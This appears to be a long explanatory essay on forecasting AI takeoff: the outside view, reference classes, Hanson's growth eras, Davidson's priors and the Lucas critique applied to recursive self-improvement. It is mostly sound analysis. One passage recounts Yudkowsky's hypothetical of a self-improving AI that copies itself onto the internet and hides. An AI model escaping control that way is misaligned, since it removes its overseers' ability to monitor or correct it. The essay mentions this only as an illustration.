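# Does "things change slowly" apply to recursive self-improvement in AI?

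## The rule that things change slowly, and what self-improving AI would be

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. Some forecasters expect it to push AI progress well beyond the pace of any earlier technology. Others expect AI to arrive later and more messily than its builders hope, as most heralded technologies have. Much of this second group's confidence comes from the general forecasting rule that things change slowly, which predates the debate about AI and is supported by a fair amount of psychological research.

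### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a group in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to estimate how long it would take to submit a draft of the textbook to the Ministry of Education (Kahneman 2007, *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*). The answers all fell between 18 months and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, the dean of a school of education, how similar groups had fared from the same stage. The dean replied that roughly 40% had never finished, that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years, and that the present group was a little below average. Although the dean knew all this, he had written down about two years himself. The book took eight years, and no school ever used it.

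The written guesses came from the *inside view*, which means forecasting from a causal model of the case at hand, here one based on the chapters already written and the pace so far. The dean's second answer came from the *outside view*, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out, without modelling the details of the present one. The past cases a forecaster treats as comparable are the *reference class*, here other groups writing a curriculum where none had existed. The *base rate* of an outcome is how often it occurred within that class, so the base rate of never finishing was about 40%. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* warns that people also use the two terms for other contrasts, such as one's own reasoning against deference to other people's.

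Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named this kind of error the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a project will take even when many of their own past projects have overrun. In their example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and bad weather doesn't delay the work. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. With ten independent things that could go wrong, each at a 10% chance, the builder avoids all of them only about 35% of the time. Most people don't intuitively account for this. The LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment in which people asked for a realistic scenario gave much the same answers as people asked for their best case.

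Kahneman and Tversky recommended a forecast between the average of the reference class and the forecaster's own impression from the details of the case. The less predictable the outcome, the closer the forecast should be to the average. They wrote that nobody had tested their procedures systematically, and that knowing the record of similar cases guards against wild predictions but doesn't guarantee accurate ones.

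They also admitted that some problems are close to unique, so hardly any record exists to consult. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. But in the same report they warned that close involvement with a problem makes it look more unique than it is. That warning applies to anyone who claims that self-improving AI has no precedent. Such a person may have noticed a real exception or may be in the position of the curriculum group, and can't tell which from the feeling that the case is exceptional.

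### Four rules of thumb

When the reference class is very wide (most years, most inventions, most plans), the outside view shrinks to a handful of rules of thumb:

- Things usually change slowly.
- New technology spreads later than its enthusiasts expect.
- Existing trends continue.
- Forecasts that need a long chain of specific events usually fail.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics of AI catastrophe relied on the first of these rules. The rule about enthusiasts is more or less the planning fallacy applied to a whole industry, and applying it requires deciding which industry AI resembles. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* classes AI with electricity and the internet. Both were major inventions, and the essay grants that a "normal" technology can transform a society.

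The four rules that people tend to recite together often agree, but they can conflict. If some measure of AI has been growing very quickly, extrapolating the trend yields a forecast of large change next year, while "things usually change slowly" yields a forecast of little change. Someone who appeals to "the outside view" in that situation still has to say which rule they mean.

The rule about long chains is the easiest to misapply, because it counts against only one particular path. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has about a 35% chance of happening exactly as described, but other scenarios may lead to the same end, and their chances add up. Late buildings are so common because there are many ways for a building to be late. This distinction came up in a written debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI takeoff would be sudden, and the AI researcher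 Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky sketched a story in which a laboratory sets an AI to improving itself, gets excited, gives the result ten times the computing power, and ends up with a system that copies itself onto the internet and hides. He immediately added that readers keep mistaking such sketches for the core of his view, when he means them only as examples of what nobody has ruled out. That is a fair reply to the objection about chains, but it leaves open how likely all the paths are when taken together, and a vivid story about one of them is little help in estimating that.

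### Slow, steady and continuous

People who say "things change slowly" tend to conflate three claims. Change is *slow* when little happens per year. It is *steady* when the growth rate is constant, so each doubling takes the same time. It is *continuous* when the quantity passes through all the intermediate levels without jumping.

A quantity that doubles every four months at a constant rate of about 19% a month grows steadily and continuously, but it still grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. An economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. The table shows both over one year, along with two less regular cases, each starting from 1.

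| Pattern | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months | Slow? | Steady? | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles every four months | 2 | 4 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| First doubling takes four months, each later one three quarters as long as the last | 2 | about 5 | about 29 | No | No | Yes |
| Stays at 1, then goes to 8 overnight in the last week | 1 | 1 | 8 | No | No | No |

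A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and so does one that stays flat and then jumps eightfold overnight at the end of the year. Someone who checks after eight months would see a fourfold rise in the first and no change in the second. Continuous change therefore gives warning, but not necessarily much time. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates speed from continuity in its textbook for the same reason, and notes that even a fast takeoff could be continuous.

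The case with shrinking doubling times is the hard one for trend extrapolation, because after four months it looks exactly like the steady case. A forecaster who extends the line will predict 8 by the end of the year, which is too low by a factor of more than three, even though there was never a sudden jump. Most of the argument over self-improvement is about whether AI research could behave like this.

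### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that such a machine is "the last invention that man need ever make" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

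Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at designing machines. The explosion that Good calls unquestionable doesn't follow. It also requires each better machine to design a better one still, with gains that stay large enough and come quickly enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object at this step in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the research runs short of something that better AI cannot supply, machines can go on designing better machines while progress fades. Yudkowsky also starts from Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and treats the question as one of returns on reinvestment: a mind uses its intelligence to get more intelligence, and what happens next depends on the rate of return. Economists express the same idea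 in growth equations. On either approach, whether an explosion would happen has to be estimated, because Good's definition can't settle it.

Good also started with a machine already better than everyone at everything, whereas research laboratories are starting with less capable systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some early steps: researchers used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and now use it to write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. People did nearly all of the other work behind the 2016 and 2022 results.

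Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything since the first tools, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. Ord uses it inclusively, and the inclusive sense is the useful one here. It covers both AI that helps human researchers a little and AI that does all of the research, whether the system modifies its own files or builds an entirely new successor. It also applies whether progress explodes, runs some multiple faster than before, or speeds up briefly and then fizzles out, so a person can agree that recursive self-improvement has started and still expect nothing dramatic to come of it.

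"Intelligence explosion" ordinarily means rapidly escalating capability driven by AI's own research, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. On paper, the shrinking doublings in the table would do so by month sixteen. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real system would get there; the mathematics would stop fitting at some point before. Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* for the milder and more plausible case in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in human labour or computing power.

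### When AI gets there, and how fast it goes afterwards

Most predictions about self-improving AI combine two forecasts. The first is when AI will reach human-level research ability. The second is how long the *takeoff* will last, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. These forecasts can imply very different speeds of change. A commenter on the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagines somebody in the year 2000 who predicts a smooth, short takeoff that ends just before 2029, which at the time would have meant a long wait followed by a very quick change.

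Even the duration depends on where one starts measuring. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to all of them, supposing that it gets there by 2100. He gave about a 25% chance to less than a year and about 50% to less than three years. For going from 20% to all of the tasks in AI research alone, he gave about 10% to less than a year and about 30% to less than three years. He expected this second period to be longer because AI would reach 20% of the tasks in AI research before it reached 20% in the economy as a whole. Both periods end roughly where a takeoff in the sense above begins.

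The labels add to the confusion because "slow" means different things to different writers. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, and a fast one as one that lasts minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Bostrom would probably have called such a takeoff moderate.

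*Gradualists* such as Christiano expect AI to pass through intermediate stages without a sudden jump, and expect weaker systems to change the world a great deal before the strongest arrive. They reason that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will have built and used a slightly worse one.

Fast-takeoff forecasters, such as Yudkowsky, expect recursive self-improvement to take AI from human-level research to far beyond it in months or less. They accept that a slightly worse system will come first, but think it may fall short of the threshold that matters and so change very little.

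Gradualists can expect rapid change. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until AI abruptly ends the world, while several gradualists expect upheaval well before then. The "terrible term" post even argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because AI would contribute to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. In Christiano's "slow" scenario, the world economy grows at an average of about 19% a year for four years, and after that at 100%.

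## Choosing past cases to forecast from

An outside-view forecast takes three steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, counts how often each outcome occurred in it, and adjusts for whatever sets the present case apart. In Kahneman's curriculum group, the dean did all three in one conversation. He picked similar groups, recalled how they had fared, and rated the present group a little below them. The first step was easy because nobody disputed which past cases to look at.

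Forecasters disagree about which past cases to compare self-improving AI to, and that disagreement matters far more than anything they do afterwards. For example, they have used at least three reference classes to predict whether AI will sharply accelerate economic growth, and their answers range from "no" to "yes, and the world economy may then double every few weeks".

### One question, three classes

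The most dismissive comparison is with past prophecies. In the LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a user called taw grouped belief in the "singularity" (roughly, the idea that superhuman AI will transform the world) with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw claimed that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0%. Readers who disagreed could look for a better class or explain why the outside view should fail on this kind of question.

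Taw didn't list the prophecies, so nobody can check the count. Even if it's right, it isn't obvious what it has to do with AI. In the replies, another user, Roko, usefully explained that reference classes work because cases that share visible features often also share the hidden ones that determine how things turn out. Late textbooks, for example, look alike and are late for similar reasons. Forecasts of self-improving AI resemble religious prophecies in what they promise, but it's hard to see what hidden cause would make them turn out the same way.

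Belief in the failed prophecies and belief in a singularity may well share a cause, since stories about the end of the world appeal to people whether or not they are true. *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), another LessWrong post, accepts outside-view arguments of this sort because human bias can plausibly explain beliefs about very different subjects. The failed prophecies are therefore a decent reason to discount the enthusiasm of people who expect a singularity, but they are hardly any evidence about how fast AI research can go.

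Forecasting from ordinary new technologies gives a milder "no". The economist Robin Hanson described this class in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The world economy grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, and despite enormous technical change, no single technology affected the growth rate much. Hanson attributes this to the economy's many interdependent parts. Even a spectacular improvement in one part improves the whole only slightly, and further improvements in that part add less and less. He argued that even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output.

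If AI belongs in the same class as computers and plastics, it will transform some industries and leave the world's growth rate roughly unchanged. In the replies to taw's post, Yudkowsky brought up flight and nuclear weapons as inventions that an outside view based on "it has never happened" would have missed. A user called Larks answered that these inventions had not changed long-run trends, such as economic growth of about 3% a year, and doubted that AI would. Yudkowsky was talking about predicting inventions and Larks about predicting trends. A forecaster could have missed every important invention of the twentieth century and still got the growth rate of the world economy about right.

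Hanson doesn't put human-level AI in this class, though. He expects it to replace or greatly improve human labour, which earns about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so diminishing returns in one small sector wouldn't hold it back. He thinks the relevant cases are the few times the growth rate itself jumped.

### Hanson's growth eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) going back two million years. Hanson found that a handful of eras describe these estimates well. Within an era, output doubles at regular intervals, until a new way of making a living takes over and output doubles much faster. He added the growth of animal brains as a reference point before humans, though it isn't strictly comparable.

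| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Largest brain size | about 34 million years | |
| Hunting | Population | about 230,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | Population and output | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | Output | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | Output | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

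The last row is the extrapolation Hanson published in IEEE Spectrum. He added that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, then within three years of a noticeable departure from normal, the economy would be doubling every year, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and about three weeks, so the table's figure of a week to a month is shorter than its other entries imply. That figure fits better with a model Hanson prefers in the 1998 paper, in which the industrial era has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and the world is still approaching it.

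This is a problem with the second step, the counting. Hanson fitted two models to the same history, and they fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. The first adds up four exponential curves and puts the next doubling time at 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. The second combines three curves in a way that lets a new era displace the old one either abruptly or gradually, and it gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson remarked on how precise this second estimate looked. An earlier mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave one month to four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson claims only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. A reader who fully accepts Hanson's class of past cases could still forecast a doubling time anywhere from nine days to four years.

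Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the world economy's growth over the following century. The economy actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum of curves predicted 35-fold growth, while the model he prefers predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial era about forty years too late. He concluded that the timing estimates are less reliable than the growth rates. His estimates for the next transition range from decades ago to well into the next century, with one of the more natural readings at around 2075.

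One reason to distrust the whole exercise is that the data for the period before 10,000 B.C. consist of two population estimates. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a highly mathematical paper on the subject, doubted that sophisticated models are more informative than informal argument when the data are this bad. *The Outside View isn't magic* objects that three or four transitions could easily look like a pattern by coincidence. It adds that each transition already has a rough explanation, so learning more about the Industrial Revolution wouldn't change anyone's view of the origin of farming. One commenter disagreed because the last few transitions may all have come from changes in how innovations spread. If so, the transitions in Hanson's class would share a hidden cause, unlike the prophecies, but nobody in that exchange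 had strong evidence either way.

It is also possible that growth accelerated continuously rather than in separate eras. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, then 20 and more than 20. Until about 1975, this looks less like a series of jumps than like the pattern in the previous section's table where every doubling was shorter than the last. On that reading, there are no past jumps to average, and the surprise in recent history is that the acceleration stopped. Hanson did try a curve of continuous acceleration, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and reached infinity in 2004. Curves of this kind have a bad reputation. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and their paper's title gave the date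 of "Doomsday" as Friday, 13 November 2026.

Two million years of history fit the claim that growth is steady most of the time, with rare but very large speed-ups. They don't support the stronger claim that growth is steady in the long run. Davidson argues similarly in his work on explosive growth that 120 years of roughly constant growth aren't enough to rule out another increase, given how much the pace has risen over the whole of history.

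In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson uses the same class to argue against a fast takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky forecasts, in which one AI in a basement could take over the world within weeks. Whoever started each new era gained an advantage, but that advantage seems to have shrunk each time. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thinks this is partly because people have become better at sharing information and more dependent on each other, so he expects the next transition to be enormous but spread across the economy.

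### Counting years or counting doublings

Suppose now that the event has never occurred in the chosen class. Its base rate is zero, but a finite run of failures can't justify certainty. The standard way to get a number out of this is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If there have been *n* trials and *s* successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

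(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials. If taw's class held 200 prophecies and all had failed, the rule would give the next one about a 0.5% chance of coming true.

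Here is how it works for AI, with made-up but not unreasonable inputs. Suppose people have done AI research for 70 years without setting off a sharp acceleration. Then the chance of one in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. But perhaps the amount of research matters rather than time. If total research input has doubled 30 times without a sharp acceleration, the chance of one during the next doubling is 1/32, or about 3%.

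The two ways of counting soon give different forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, after *n* trials without a success, the chance of no success in the next *k* trials is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1). Counting years therefore gives the event about a 12% chance over the next ten years. Counting doublings gives it 24% if the input doubles once a year, and 39% if it doubles twice a year. If research input stopped growing, a forecaster who counts doublings would give the event no further chance of happening, while one who counts years would still add about a percent every year.

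Both forecasters use the same history and the same formula, and neither has modelled how AI works. But they differ over whether time or research causes the event, so even the simplest outside-view calculation includes a bit of inside view.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) did the serious version of this calculation for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. Its arrival is a different event from an acceleration, though many people expect one to lead to the other. Davidson asked what someone should have believed in 2021 about AGI's arrival if they had been in isolation since 1956, when the field began. Each year, this person learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived.

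Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years up to 2020, gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson thinks this is much too high. The rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so it implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would accept that. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which makes little sense. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

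Davidson fixes this by making the hidden assumptions explicit and choosing each one deliberately. The forecaster has to say when serious efforts began, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. The first trial's chance of success matters most, and Davidson's central value for it is 1 in 300 per year. At his preferred updating speed, 64 failures lower the chance only to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

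Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries should hardly change their mind after a few decades of failure, because they expected that failure. Those decades alone also can't justify a very low forecast. In Davidson's framework, anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must be relying mostly on a belief that it was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

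To choose the chance for the first trial, Davidson went back to reference classes. One contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another contains developments that transformed the nature of work, which are much rarer. He used these classes to estimate a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He describes all of these arguments as fairly weak, and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

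The result still depends considerably on what counts as a trial. At the central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when Davidson counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work and 15% when he counts computing power. The last two figures are higher because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly, which means more trials in the same years. Averaging over many versions, he arrived at about 8%, though other choices he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%.

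Davidson's forecast leaves out evidence about how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving, which he says is the most important evidence for some people. He meant his 8% as a starting point for someone who hasn't looked at the technology yet. For that purpose, the method seems sound both to people who think 8% is too low and to people who think it is too high, as long as nobody treats the figure as a finished forecast.

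### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky thinks most outside views of AI are worth even less. He calls the usual argument "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's reference class with one that supports its own view, and neither can win. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) makes this criticism of both taw's prophecies and Hanson's growth eras. If he had to choose a class, Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. That class implies that anyone who predicts business as usual will look far too conservative.

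He rightly doesn't rest his case on that class, because two examples chosen by someone who already expects an upheaval prove very little. He argues that whichever class turns out to fit will look obvious afterwards, but that doesn't help anyone choose one beforehand. If AI takes off suddenly, people will compare it to the origin of life; if growth speeds up across the whole economy, to farming; and if nothing much happens, to failed predictions of the end of the world.

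Yudkowsky accepts the experiments behind the outside view but thinks they cover a narrow kind of case. In one, researchers asked people to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, which only estimated a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they usually did.

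In such cases the forecaster has many past examples, and the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. He thinks a forecaster can reasonably rely on the past examples and ignore a student who insists that this time will be different. Self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one student's essay differs from the next, so he calls comparing those two an analogy and doesn't think it has the authority of the experiments. He would rather reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

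Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005 (Yudkowsky 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). Yudkowsky claimed that an outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that there is therefore no outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson replied that the research on the subject set no such condition. He argued that people can make useful comparisons between cases that are only loosely alike, and that the risk of bias doesn't make these comparisons worse than the alternatives, which can also be biased.

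He then suggested collecting all the cases in which somebody predicted an event and said it was unlike anything before it, and checking how many of those events happened and how long they took. Even with no other information, this would give some idea of the chances of self-improving AI, and other features of the predictions could sharpen the estimate.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he chose the class. Hanson could instead have counted predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody keeps a list of these events, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counts, and would probably remember the examples that suited their thesis. In the school curriculum case, by contrast, the right class was obvious and an expert already knew the results.

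Hanson seems right that close similarity is a matter of degree. The dean's curriculum groups also differed from one another in many ways, and a rule against comparing cases that fall below some strict standard would leave forecasters with only their own reasoning on the questions where reasoning most easily goes wrong. But his proposed class shows that selection is a serious problem, because small decisions about what to include could move the answer from very unlikely to quite likely. He described data that somebody could collect, but he didn't have it himself. Kahneman and Tversky advise staying close to the class average when outcomes are hard to predict, which is of little use when people can't agree on the class.

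Yudkowsky accused Hanson of trying to end the conversation. Hanson replied in the comments to Yudkowsky's post that he had spent more time than most people engaging with the arguments for a singularity, and that the growth eras were only one of his points. He also described inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. An outside view relies on surface features already known to be useful, while an inside view relies on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He objected that nobody had shown the concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improvement" to be reliable for forecasting.

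Hanson later turned this into a rule for choosing classes, in an answer that the LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes. He prefers concepts that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems, because new theories about distant matters are very easy to invent and very hard to test. The rule favours growth rates, which economists have long worked with, over "huge changes in the nature of optimization", which nobody has tested on anything. It also favours whatever existing disciplines happen to study, which is a drawback if the event being forecast really is new.

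*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes at once, weighting each by its relevance, and adjusting the result with an inside view where the forecaster knows something definite. Davidson's report works much like this. People can still argue about the weights, but a forecaster who gives 60% to ordinary technologies and 10% to growth eras has made a specific claim that others can dispute. The post also asks people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" hides the forecaster's choice of reference class.

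Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wants people to stop using the term "outside view". He was once enthusiastic about it, but found that people were applying it to reference classes, trend extrapolation, averages of several methods, deference to experts, bias correction, gut feelings about what is likely, and the sense that something sounds too weird to be true. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thinks all of these methods have their place, but objects that the experiments support reference classes in particular, and that using the same name for the other methods makes them seem to have that support too. For example, "On the outside view, this seems unlikely" sounds like the result of a study even when the speaker only means that it sounds like science fiction.

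Kokotajlo suggests that people name the method they are using, such as "I'm extrapolating this trend", "I'm deferring to these experts" or "this just sounds weird to me". That seems clearly right for arguments about self-improving AI, where people use the same name for all four rules of thumb, including the ones that conflict. Once someone has said which rule they mean, others can ask how well that rule has worked.

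### How well the rules have done

There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts over decades are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Over shorter periods, the evidence favours base rates. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier project on political forecasts, which covered one to five years, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

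The best long-range test comes from a side branch of the same project, reported in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts and educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022. Experts beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

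So some forecasts for 25 years ahead do contain information. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. A more basic limit here is that they picked these subjects because the subjects change slowly. A variable qualified only if it changed in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. The results therefore show that experts can sometimes tell which cases are more likely to change when change is known to be slow, but they can't show that most things change slowly. Change that is slow in this sense can still be abrupt. For example, a country can go decades without nuclear weapons and then suddenly announce a successful test.

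The study also describes a mistake people make when they reason from slow change, which is to treat a small yearly risk as a small long-term risk. An event that probably won't happen in any given year may still be likely over the next fifty. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one over a century is about 63%. Some forecasters implicitly average the yearly risks and get 1% for the whole century. Tetlock and colleagues note that people generally underestimate how fast risk adds up.

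Solar power is a case where the assumption of slow change failed badly. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) compared past projections from energy models with the actual cost of solar power. For the 2010s, modellers typically projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by a few percent a year, but it fell by around 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 3% a year cuts the cost by about a quarter, while a fall of 15% a year cuts it by about four fifths. The modellers had a long record of falling costs, but they kept assuming that the fall was about to slow down.

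Solar costs fell along a fairly regular exponential path, so the case is evidence for steady, continuous change and against slow change. Extending the existing trend would have produced much better forecasts than the official-looking models did. The case doesn't support expecting an acceleration, because a forecast of ever-faster falls would also have been wrong.

Extending a trend can also fail, as it did for processor speed. For decades, chips carried out single sequences of instructions faster and faster, through several changes in the underlying technology, and an outside view based on that record would have predicted further gains. *Model Combination and Adjustment* points out that the trend broke in 2004 because of heat and energy use, and presents this as a success for the inside view. A commenter suspected hindsight, and another participant then checked the chip industry's old planning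 reports. Engineers had identified the physical problems well in advance and warned that progress might stall around the time it did. But the same reports kept listing speed targets that turned out to be far too optimistic, and didn't cut them sharply until the 2007 edition.

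## Why self-improvement is said to break the rule

A trend can break upwards as well as downwards, and some people expect self-improving AI to cause an upward break. Their argument depends on who did the research behind all the past cases:

1. Human researchers produced all past technological progress, and their speed and basic ability stayed roughly constant throughout.
2. The rates of progress on record are therefore the rates that such researchers achieve.
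3. A rule of thumb drawn from those rates, such as "things change slowly", is reliable for as long as such researchers do the work.
4. Once AI does the research and the research produces better AI, the speed and ability of the researchers become an output of progress and rise with it.
5. From then on, the old rates are no longer a reliable guide.

The conclusion removes only one reason to expect slow change, and someone who accepts all five steps could still expect slow progress. Good argued for the much stronger conclusion that an explosion must follow.

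Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, supports the first step by pointing out that all known technology came from brains of essentially one design, with a volume of about 1,250 cubic centimetres. He thinks any evolution of the human brain over the past ten thousand years has been far too small to matter here. This is fairly convincing about brains but less so about researchers, who are far more numerous than they were two centuries ago, better educated, and equipped with computers. A critic can therefore say that progress has long been improving research ability, and that the old rates already include the effect.

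### The Lucas critique

The third step has a precedent in economics. In American data, inflation once tended to be high when unemployment was low, and low when unemployment was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. It seemed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it gave that up to push unemployment down further, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high.

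In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical regularity can fail when the process behind it changes, however well it fits existing data. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. To predict the effects of a new policy, they should model the things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out the regularity from those.

Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors engineers can fit in a given area doubles about every 18 months. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended the trend in computing power until a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why computers would keep improving at the same pace once minds that powerful could design them. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep the trend going.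 He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the minds' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky adds that this was an off-the-cuff answer and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

Yudkowsky thinks engineers cause the trend in chip improvement, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008) explains why the historical data can't settle this. Human researchers get through one year of thinking per calendar year, so the data fit "chips improve with calendar time" exactly as well as "chips improve with the time researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building". The two hypotheses make different predictions only if researchers speed up, which has never happened.

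Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours to show which hypothesis he finds more believable. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as many years of thinking as separate the birth of Socrates from the death of Alan Turing in less than 21 hours. He asks whether anyone would still expect them to need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computers. It's hard to say yes, though someone could reasonably answer that the factory would still take a while to build.

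That answer points to a limit of the Lucas critique, which doesn't show the direction or size of a change in trend. Moore's law also held through several changes in how engineers made chips, so a change in the process can break a trend only if it affects whatever sets the pace.

Yudkowsky's report also describes a case in which extrapolating from the record would have failed badly. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. Anyone who had seen only the readings would have expected it to flatten out again after the next pull. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

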